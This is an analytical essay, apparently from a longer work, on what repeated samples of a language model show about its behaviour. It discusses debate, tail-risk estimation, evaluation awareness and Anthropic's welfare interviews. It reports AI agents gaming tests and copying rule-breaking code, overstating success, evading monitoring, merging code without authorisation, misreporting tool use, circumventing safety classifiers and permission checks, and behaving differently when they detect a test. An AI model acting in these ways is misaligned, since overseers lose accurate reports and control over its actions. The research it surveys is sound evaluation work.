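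To make δ positive, Liu and colleagues trained models on their own disagreements. For each mathematics problem, they sampled eight answers from the model, showed it two that usually conflicted, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer after reading both. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3 8B averaged 54.2 percent when they voted and 53.6 percent after a round of debate. With the new training, they averaged 56.7 percent when they voted and 61.6 percent after debate.

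On most of the tests, scores rose over the first few rounds and then fell. Liu and colleagues explain the fall by the copies' growing similarity. If the correlation between any two copies' answers is ρ, then N copies are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones in a vote. At a correlation of 0.5, five copies are worth 1.7.

The net effect of a debate is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides questions into those the majority vote gets right, those only a minority gets right, and those nobody gets right. Suppose 100 questions fall into these groups as 70, 20 and 10. If debate corrects eight of the 20 and one of the 10, but makes five of the 70 wrong, the net gain is four questions.

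Debate seems to help newer models more. In Zhao's tests, it gained almost nothing over a vote with Qwen2.5 3B but had a lasting advantage with Qwen3 4B. Across eight question sets, ordinary debate with Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote of 20 samples. Most of that difference comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50 percent and the vote 30. On the other seven sets, debate's average advantage was less than one percentage point.

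### Criticising one's own answer

A single copy can also look for faults in its own answer. Choi's theorem covers this as the special case in which a copy reads only what it wrote before. The copy adds a ball for its own answer each time, so its view becomes more fixed but no more accurate on average. Any improvement must come from the copy's ability to recognise a mistake after making it.

Du tested ChatGPT in 2023 without training it for the task. When copies revised their own answers, they did better on arithmetic but worse on exam questions, where accuracy fell from 63.9 to 57.7 percent.

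In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identifies the setting as a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than people who did not. The larger models could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries, but the small ones could not.

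The three tasks require different abilities: producing a good answer, telling a good answer from a bad one, and saying what is wrong with a bad one. To measure the second, Saunders and colleagues asked the model whether an answer contained flaws and normalised the probability of "Yes", as in Keeling and Street's *Fight Club* example. They then compared how well the model recognised flawed answers with how well it pointed out the flaws. They found no clear trend of critique catching up with recognition as models grew. Their models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words.

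If a system bases a report on written critiques, and a copy reviewing the claim "I always ask before deleting files" writes nothing damaging, the claim may still have a flaw that the same copy would have flagged if asked a yes-or-no question. A copy may also criticise a claim that has no flaw. Saunders and colleagues made the model write a critique even of a perfect answer, so a critique was not evidence of a fault. They used the yes-or-no score to decide whether to ask for one. Their models date from 2022, and the gap between critiques and yes-or-no answers may be quite different today, but a developer can measure it on a current model in the same way.

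Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks so that the critic would also know about any mistake the answering model "knows about". But the critic also shares the model's false beliefs, so it will find nothing wrong with an answer that relies on them.

The critic may also treat a text differently depending on who wrote it. The best comparison comes from a study of cheating rather than criticism. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed coding agents code that broke the rules. When the code was labelled as a teammate's, 84 of 84 agents cheated too, compared with 72 of 84 when the same code was labelled as the agent's own earlier attempt. The difference is modest and doesn't show whether a critic would be harsher or kinder to its own work, but the code was identical, so the label alone had an effect. A developer who wants a critique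 of the text itself can hide its author or attribute it to someone fictional, as Nan and colleagues did with "Tom".

### Readers that change what they read

Unlike a vote, a debate changes the copies' answers. A copy's answer after the debate may be better than its first, but it is no longer evidence of what the copy would have said alone.

In Vaid's experiments, agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and its weights never changed. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared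 with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer that read the submissions rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. To explain the copying, Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may work as permission, and that the record also gives the agent a working method it might not have thought of.

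Cheating spread from copy to copy. In networks of 256 agents, one agent was set up to cheat from the start, and each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Honest copies could reduce cheating by objecting to it. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings.

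The influence came mostly from the text still in the agent's conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and followed the rule in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

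Suppose a developer wants to know how often GPT-5.6 Luna cheats on such problems. Ten separate runs would suggest a rate of about 7 percent. If ten copies share a record instead, there is a roughly even chance that at least one cheats unprompted (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), and if the system accepts that copy's work, most of the others may follow in the next round. One shared record might therefore produce a rate near zero and another a rate near 100 percent. Although both rates would correctly describe what those copies did, neither would estimate how often a copy cheats alone.

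In Du's procedure, every copy answers separately before reading the others' answers, so the system already has an independent sample. If it saves those first answers, it can report both how often each one occurred and where the group settled. The final consensus alone doesn't show how common each first answer was, because ten copies that agreed from the start can reach the same consensus as ten that came to agree after reading one copy's persuasive answer.

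### First answers and considered views

One could reply that the first answer is a poor guide to belief. Someone asked to multiply 17 by 24 may blurt out 398, check the working and say 408. Few people would say that this person believed the answer was 398. Similarly, the copy that counted 225 gems in the chest made a mistake and dropped the figure once it saw a better solution. On a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's, a copy's readiness to give up an answer when shown a mistake can be as much a part of what it believes as the answer itself. The answer it settles on might then be the better candidate for the model's belief, and debate would be a way to find it.

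The reply is most convincing when a copy changes its mind for a reason. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping the proposed answers fixed and changing the evidence presented with them. Correct evidence shifted the model's final choice, although the number of copies behind each answer stayed the same. So copies can respond to arguments as well as to head counts. But Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, and it would be odd to call that careful thought. Even the effect of the "accepted" label is hard to classify, because an agent might reasonably take acceptance as a sign of what its employer permits, but its instructions still contained the rule.

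Repeated debates may also settle on different answers. The bag model resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The proportions eventually stop changing, but the value they reach depends on the early draws. If the urn starts with seven balls for one answer and three for the other, the second answer ends up in the majority about 9 percent of the time. If copies behave at all like this, a single debate shows only one place the model's views could have ended up. Finding out whether the model has a stable considered view takes many debates, each starting from fresh answers. Ten debates among five copies, each giving a first answer and two revisions, would require 150 answers. The result would be another frequency report, such as "the copies settled on the A59 in nine debates of ten".

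A considered view also answers only some questions. Thinking longer may well improve the assistant's answer about which road passes through two towns, or whether it is right to delete a user's files without asking. But it doesn't establish how often the assistant actually deletes files without asking. Even if ten copies debated until they all agreed that one should ask first, a new run that opened the folder the next morning would not have read the debate and might still delete the files.

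## Why a report on many runs may not fit the run that acts

A self-sampling report describes many runs, but a single run acts. If a file is deleted, for example, it is because one run wrote the command to delete it. A report can therefore be accurate about the many runs and still be a poor guide to what that one run will do.

### What a frequency report gets right

One could object that a policy is a set of probabilities and that a run is one draw from it. If a tester samples the assistant in the same context in which it will act, the share of runs that ask permission estimates the probability that the next run will ask, just as a thousand throws of a loaded die can be used to estimate the odds for the next throw.

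This objection is correct. A frequency report does describe the policy if it covers enough runs, all from the context in which the system acts. It can't be used to predict which kind of run a user will get, but before the run starts, nobody could make a better forecast without knowing the state of the decoder's random number generator.

The figure does go out of date once the run begins. Suppose the assistant reasons before it acts. In 70 percent of runs the reasoning concludes that the user should confirm, and the assistant then asks 98 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent it concludes that the request already gives permission, and the assistant then asks 5 percent of the time. Over all runs, the probability of asking is

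0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.70.

The report "seven times in ten" is right before a run begins reasoning, but afterward the right figure for that run is either 98 percent or 5 percent. Smolin and Wilder found a milder version of this in models that reasoned before they gave a probability. Someone who can read the reasoning of a run in progress has better evidence about that run than the tally provides.

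A report goes wrong when it leaves out part of the distribution, when the sample is too small to include an act, when the tester samples in a different context, or when the combining rule produces a view that no run has. The number of runs is not a problem in itself.

### What a majority leaves out

The majority report "I ask before deleting files" is wrong in three of the ten folder runs. It still correctly predicts the most likely outcome of the next run, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to back up the folder first.

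Safety tests that draw one answer per prompt have a similar weakness. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received answers with different labels.

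For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5 percent of the time. That is reassuring for a tester who wants to know the majority answer, but it says little about the minority. One request for a copyrighted passage produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. A majority report would be "refuses", which was true of half the runs. (Some of the changes came from the labelling. At temperature zero, the labelling model alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen2.5 7B's label changed.)

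### Acts too rare for the sample

A frequency report keeps the minority, but it can only list what the sample contains. If each run does something with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each run, the chance that it occurs in none of 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The tester will probably not see it, and the report will still be accurate about all 50 runs.

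Testers can also work backward from a clean sample to the rates it doesn't rule out. They usually set the upper limit at the rate where a clean sample would occur 5 percent of the time. For 50 runs, solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.058, or 5.8 percent. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives 6 percent.

| Runs, all clean | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a 1% act | Chance of missing a 0.01% act |
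|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 | 5% |

If the assistant had asked permission in all ten folder runs, it could still be deleting files without asking a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption but warns that shared serving conditions can make repeated outputs resemble one another. Fifty runs would then provide less information than fifty independent ones, and the true rate could be higher than the limit in the table.

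Developers have found real misbehaviour at rates a small sample would often miss. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2 percent of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in about the same share. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation. A sample of fifty runs has a 36 percent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 2 percent of runs.

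Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a much rarer case. Internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and sometimes starting subagents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and it served the user's task rather than a separate goal. A tester would need at least 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one such act, yet a million completions at a rate of 0.01 percent would contain about a hundred.

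A long task also gives a rare act more chances to occur. If an agent makes 100 decisions about files in a task, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an unauthorised deletion, it will make at least one such deletion in about 63 percent of tasks. A tester who samples single decisions has to convert the rate per decision into a rate per task before applying it to whole tasks.

#### Ten thousand answers to each request

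Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer can hide. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any of the tricks people use to get around safety training. They first took one answer to each request by greedy decoding, then drew 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

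| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi 4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column means that for 74 percent of the requests, at least one of Llama 3.1 8B's 10,000 answers was harmful, not that the model gives harmful answers 74 percent of the time. That may be a very small risk for a user who asks once, but a company whose model answers the same kind of request every few seconds is likely to see a harmful answer before long.

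The figures also depend on the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The exact totals are therefore less certain than the finding that a small sample can miss rare harmful answers.

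### Estimating what the sample doesn't contain

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives output x the probability p(x), and the altered model gives it q(x), the estimated rate of harm is

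(1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · h(x_i),

where k is the number of samples and h(x_i) is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Five hundred samples from the original would usually contain no harmful answers, while 500 from the altered model would contain about 50. If each of those is a thousand times more likely in the altered model than in the original, each counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

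The method requires access to the model's weights, so an assistant that can only start ordinary copies of itself can't use it. The altered model also has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so its accuracy on an agent's long task is unknown.

A further difficulty is that users will send a deployed system requests that no tester has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst of these from a smaller set of test requests. They find the probability that the model shows the behaviour in question for each test request, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

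Their rule is that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most dangerous request in a typical hundred has a 10⁻⁶ probability of working, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. The rule then predicts about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2 percent and 1.7 percent. A developer who tested 1,000 requests, the worst of which worked once in 10,000 attempts, could therefore expect one of 100,000 requests to work about once in 60 attempts.

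Jones and colleagues fitted this rule to the ten highest values in each test set. In one comparison, they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error is large when deciding whether a 1 percent risk is acceptable, but such a forecast is still far better than concluding from a clean test that the risk is zero. The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, so it can extend a small sample to a large deployment of the same kind but can't correct for a different context.

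### Sampling in one context and acting in another

Testers seldom sample copies in the context where the assistant will act. Giving the copies an invented folder comes closer to that context than asking them a question in an idle chat, but invented scenarios were generally a weak guide in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

Even a small change in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used one model, Grok 3, to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that kept its meaning. For one request, the estimated probability that another model, Phi 4, would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most dangerous rewording. A report on how often the original wording led to harmful answers, however many runs it included, would not have shown the risk from the rewording.

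In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the difference by sampling in real conversations. They took conversations between users and an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with those after release.

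When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, these simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Exact rates were harder to predict. On the researchers' main score, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates had changed little.

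The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recent conversations. The weights and text matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the set-up, such as the sampling software or the tools. Differences in the set-up explained most of the largest errors. A tester can therefore sample the same model in the same conversation and still get the wrong rate, because the tools are also part of the context.

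Long tasks make this harder, since an agent may use tools hundreds of times and each result affects what it does next. Nobody would let an untested model repeat those actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in coding sessions. They then showed a third model a real session and an imitated one and asked it which was real. With a basic imitation, the third model chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. That is encouraging, but an imitated session can look real and still differ in the detail that would have led the agent to misbehave.

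Showing the report to the run that acts also changes that run's context. A run that reads "in seven runs of ten I asked" might take asking as the norm, or it might infer from the other three that deleting is acceptable. A record of what other copies did can change behaviour a great deal, as it did with Vaid's coding agents. Reading the report could therefore make it inaccurate for even the first run that sees it.

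### When the model recognises a test

The model may recognise a test as a test, and this difference from real use would affect every copy. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

Conventional tests can be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of those from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

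A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed success rates, and the direction of the change depended on whether the description was correct.

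The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. For example, an assistant that thinks the folder is a test of thoroughness might delete files it would leave alone in an office. Its rate of unauthorised deletions would then be higher in the test than in real use.

In a small experiment, merely telling a newer model that it was being tested had a strong effect on its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. If the result holds, a tester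 who ran a thousand copies with the line included would get a precise figure of about 7 percent, which is only about a fifth of the rate without the line.

Test recognition would matter less if testers knew how to correct for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools for reading a model's internal states to examine transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so nobody can adjust the audit's results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so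 often remarked that it was being tested.

### A view that no copy holds

Even if every copy is in the right context, the rule that combines their answers can introduce an error of its own. Suppose the assistant should delete files only if they have a backup (P) and are out of date (Q). Three copies look at the same folder:

| | P: the files have a backup | Q: the files are out of date | P and Q: delete them |
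|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 2 | yes | no | no |
| Copy 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each copy is consistent. Most copies accept that the files have a backup, and most accept that the files are out of date, but most deny that both are true. A report of the majority answer to each of the three questions would contradict itself and describe none of the copies.

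The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise when several judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether someone broke it, and so whether that person is liable. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once: accept any consistent set of views from each voter, give all voters equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

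Consulting more copies doesn't help, and can make the contradiction more likely. If the policy produces the three patterns in the table equally often, three random copies will include one of each, and so produce the contradiction, only 22 percent of the time. Among 101 copies, about two-thirds will accept P, two-thirds will accept Q and one-third will accept both, so the majority's answers will contradict each other more than 99 percent of the time.

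A system can avoid the contradiction by having its copies vote on only some of the questions. If they vote on P and Q, and the system infers from the results whether to delete the files, it deletes them, although two of the three copies would have kept them. If they vote only on whether to delete the files, the system keeps them, but it can't give the majority's views on P and Q as its reasons.

With a third condition, the system can even overrule every copy. Suppose the assistant should also check that nobody else uses the files, and each of three copies doubts a different condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so a system that votes on each condition separately deletes the files, even though each copy acting alone would have kept them.

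Reporting frequencies avoids the contradiction. The shares in the first example are 67 percent for P, 67 percent for Q and 33 percent for both, and these are consistent, as shares taken from consistent copies always are. But separate frequencies can still mislead someone who wants to know what a whole run looks like. Suppose the assistant has three safeguards (listing the files, making a backup and asking permission) and applies each in seven runs out of ten. If the same three runs skip all the safeguards, the other seven apply all three. If every omission falls in a different run, nine runs skip one safeguard each and only one run applies all three. Each safeguard's frequency is seven in ten in both cases. A tester can avoid this problem by counting whole runs and recording which answers or actions occurred together.

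### When the ensemble is what acts

Some products use several runs to produce one answer. Google describes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, as developing many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them before it answers. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, introduced a month earlier, also works on a problem in parallel. Because the user receives an answer from the ensemble, a report on single runs doesn't describe the system that produced it.

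How far the two differ depends on how the product combines its runs. Suppose five independent copies each propose what to do with the folder, and the system then carries out one plan. It might follow the majority. Or it might prefer whichever plan finishes most of the job, which would favour any copy that wants to delete at once. These are the chances that it deletes files without asking:

| | One run | Majority of five | Any one of five |
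|---|---|---|---|
| Common act | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Rare act | 1% | 0.001% | 5% |

Requiring a majority of the copies to agree makes the rare act a thousand times rarer, while acting on any single copy's proposal makes it five times as common. The weights and the behaviour of each copy are the same in both cases, so nobody could find the product's rate by studying the model alone. The tester has to sample the whole product, including the rule that combines the copies' proposals. Fifty samples of a product that consults five copies take 250 runs, but they support conclusions about rare acts no better than any other 50 samples.

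A product can also consult five copies before it answers a question but send only one agent to clean up a folder. When a user asks whether it checks before deleting files, at least three of the five copies reply "I ask first" 84 percent of the time, but the agent asks only 70 percent of the time.

Combining runs also prevents harm only if it happens before any run does something irreversible. If five agents work on the user's real folder at once and the product merges their reports afterwards, the vote affects only what the user reads. If each agent has a 30 percent chance of deleting files without asking, at least one will do so 83 percent of the time, and the merged report may still be "I asked first."

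## What an overseer can conclude from such a report

An overseer is anyone who has to decide how far to rely on a model, such as a developer preparing a release or an office manager about to give an assistant access to shared folders. Suppose the manager asks 300 copies of the assistant whether they check before deleting files, and all 300 answer yes. The case for handing over the folders then goes:

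1. The copies agree.
2. Their agreement shows that the model has a disposition.
3. That disposition will govern what the next run does.
4. So the manager can trust what the next run does.

Each line can be true while the next is false, and many uses of a report don't need all four.

### From agreement to trust

Agreement among 300 copies is strong evidence that the model is disposed to give that answer, but only in the context in which the copies were asked. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) shows how narrow such a disposition can be. Anthropic tests its models for spiritual talk, such as mantras and proclamations about the cosmos, by letting two copies converse. Claude Opus 4.5 talked this way in only 5 percent of those conversations, but in 98 percent of cases when Korpman had a single copy produce a monologue instead. Repeating the two-copy test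 a thousand times would have measured the 5 percent rate very precisely without revealing the 98 percent rate.

An overseer needs separate evidence that a model's answers match its actions before using those answers to predict what it will do. They matched in the ten folder runs, which the tester knew from watching each copy both answer and act. In Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, models' plain self-reports were almost useless for predicting their behaviour.

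A disposition that governs the next act may still be a bad one. For example, an assistant that deletes files without asking in every run is perfectly predictable. How reliable an assistant has to be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If it saves the manager ten minutes per clean-up and an unauthorised deletion loses 20 hours of work, the manager breaks even at one such deletion in 120 clean-ups, or 0.83 percent. Three hundred runs of the real task without an unauthorised deletion rule out only rates above about 1 percent, so the manager would need about 360 such runs.

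| What the overseer wants to do | What agreement has to show | What else the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer a user will get | A disposition to answer that way | That the copies ran in the user's context |
| Let the assistant clean folders | A disposition that governs its actions | How it behaves on the real task, how often it could go wrong unseen, and what a mistake costs |
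| Decide how to treat the model | A state or interest behind the answer | Whether the answer would change if the state did |
| Find out what happened to a folder yesterday | Nothing, because the copies were not there | What the run that cleaned it actually did |

### Anthropic's welfare interviews

The third use in the table has a well-documented example. Anthropic thinks its models' experiences or interests might matter morally, and it interviews the models about their circumstances before release. In April 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.6 interview Claude Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 topics, including Mythos Preview's lack of long-term memory and its dealings with abusive users. Opus 4.6 varied its style, persona and follow-up questions between interviews. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview gave its overall view and rated its feelings about the topic on a seven-point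 scale. Another model then judged how well the final views on each topic matched. The average score was above 8, where 8 meant "highly consistent".

Anthropic published only the opinions that appeared in most interviews, but it gave frequencies for the ratings. Of these, 43.2 percent were mildly negative, 20.9 percent neutral, 33.8 percent mildly positive and 2.1 percent more extreme. This spread is compatible with the high consistency score because it pools all 17 topics. A model's ratings can differ between topics yet stay steady within each one, such as consistently negative ratings about abusive users.

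In July, Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 5 about 25 times on each of 41 questions. Its average consistency was 7.56 out of 10, where 8 means "essentially the same position". The wording of the consistency scale had changed, so this is poor evidence that Opus 5 is less consistent than Mythos Preview. Some interviewers pushed the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, which moved its average rating by only 0.58 points on the seven-point scale. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was again highly consistent in September. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the November welfare assessment.

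Because the interviewer varied, these results are much better evidence than a thousand repetitions of one question. They support the claim that Opus 5 tends to take a mildly positive view of its situation when interviewed about it. Its average rating was 4.66, the highest of any model measured, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 5 is mildly positive.

The interviews don't establish what Opus 5 expresses while it works. In comparisons under deployment conditions, Anthropic found negative emotion 1.3 to 1.5 times as often in Opus 5 as in previous models, although it remained mild and rare. Transcripts from its training were also slightly less positive than those of Opus 4.8, at 4.17 against 4.24 on a seven-point scale. These differences are small, and a person can be content with a job and still get frustrated while doing it. But an overseer who had seen only the interviews would probably have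 guessed that negative emotion had become rarer.

Another kind of test supports one thing Opus 5 often said in the interviews, that it wanted a say in its training and deployment. When Anthropic made it choose between changes to its own circumstances and more helpful answers for users, it ranked such consultation among its highest priorities. On a dispositional account of belief, showing a belief in two different ways is stronger evidence than showing it in the same way twice. But both were still text about hypothetical changes, and interpreting them took care. Under an earlier version of the prompt, Opus 5 had reasoned that it would refuse to harm users anyway, so it could safely pick the option that benefited itself. A tester who counted only the choices would have concluded that it was willing to harm users for its own welfare.

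#### An estimate that fell

In the automated interviews, Opus 5 put the probability that it is a moral patient at 41 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic also held three manual interviews in which the model received internal documents about its development, technical papers and a draft of its own system card, and could question a researcher. Its estimates in those interviews ranged from 15 to 35 percent.

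Anthropic suggests that these copies may have anchored on the answers in Mythos 5's system card, which they had read. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls adding such documents "stacking the deck". Alternatively, the documents may have contained good reasons for a lower figure. Revising an estimate after reading the relevant papers does not show that a person had no view before.

The comparison can't settle whether anchoring explains the estimates. The manual interviews differed from the automated ones in their documents, interviewer and length, and there were only three manual interviews. If half of all estimates fell below 41 percent regardless of the documents, all three would do so by chance one time in eight. A cleaner experiment would change only the documents. Some copies would read the earlier system card as published, some would read it without its estimates, and some would read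 it with 70 percent in place of the real figure. If the answers moved toward 70 percent in the last group, anchoring would be the explanation.

Whatever caused the fall, it limits what an overseer can conclude from the consistency score. Opus 5's answers barely changed when interviewers pressed it, but this answer may have changed a good deal when the model had more to read. An overseer who wants the model's view of its own status has to specify how much the model should know when it answers.

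### If training taught the answer

Opus 5 raised the possibility itself. In 74.1 percent of responses it noted that it might be answering positively only because it had learned to in training. An overseer can treat this as a choice between two hypotheses: the copies agree because each is reporting a state the model has, or they agree because training taught the words whatever the state. The odds between them after the interviews are

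P(state | agreement) / P(taught | agreement) = [P(state) / P(taught)] × [P(agreement | state) / P(agreement | taught)].

If we would expect the same answer from every copy under either hypothesis, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the overseer interviews 25 copies or 25,000.

An answer that a model was taught can still be true, just as most people know their blood group because somebody told them. An overseer could test whether the model is reporting its current state or repeating its training by changing the state, leaving the training alone, and seeing whether the answer changes. Lindsey's experiments did this by altering a model's activations and then asking what it noticed.

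The history of an answer gives weaker evidence. Anthropic interviewed versions of Opus 5 at regular intervals during its later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, its answers varied much more and were sometimes incoherent. Most views settled early in the stage. The consistency therefore came from training, but training could have either supplied the answers or made the model coherent enough to have any. A few views kept changing. The share of responses leaning against Anthropic's right to create Claude rose from 0 to 18 percent and then fell to 9. Anthropic doesn't train for either answer and is unsure why this happened.

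Anthropic saw a large jump in its models' self-rated sentiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which the company's constitution was a large part of training. It did not establish that the constitution caused the jump. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that a later model's answers looked like those of a model trained in how to respond to welfare questions.

Critics who agree that training shapes the answers disagree about whether it raises or lowers them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks it makes models more likely to claim moral status. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he points out that the constitution describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and argues that this in effect trains Claude to think it may be conscious. Mowshowitz thinks models have reason to report some chance of moral patienthood, whether or not they are moral patients,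 and suspects that training has lowered the figure they report. If twenty-five copies all answered 41 percent, that would fit both views equally well.

Opus 5's most common caveat, which appeared in 96.9 percent of responses, was that its own reports are unreliable because it can't introspect well. If agreement among copies were enough to make a self-report credible, this one would be the most credible, and it would be a reason to doubt the others. But the model could have learned the caveat in training too. Anthropic makes a similar point about the model's other frequent caveat, that it may have learned to answer positively. The company considers that worry valid but doesn't count the model's raising it as evidence that training has distorted its reports, since the training data may contain more discussion of how training could do so. The training data could equally explain the mildly positive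 ratings.

### Using copies to learn what one run cannot tell

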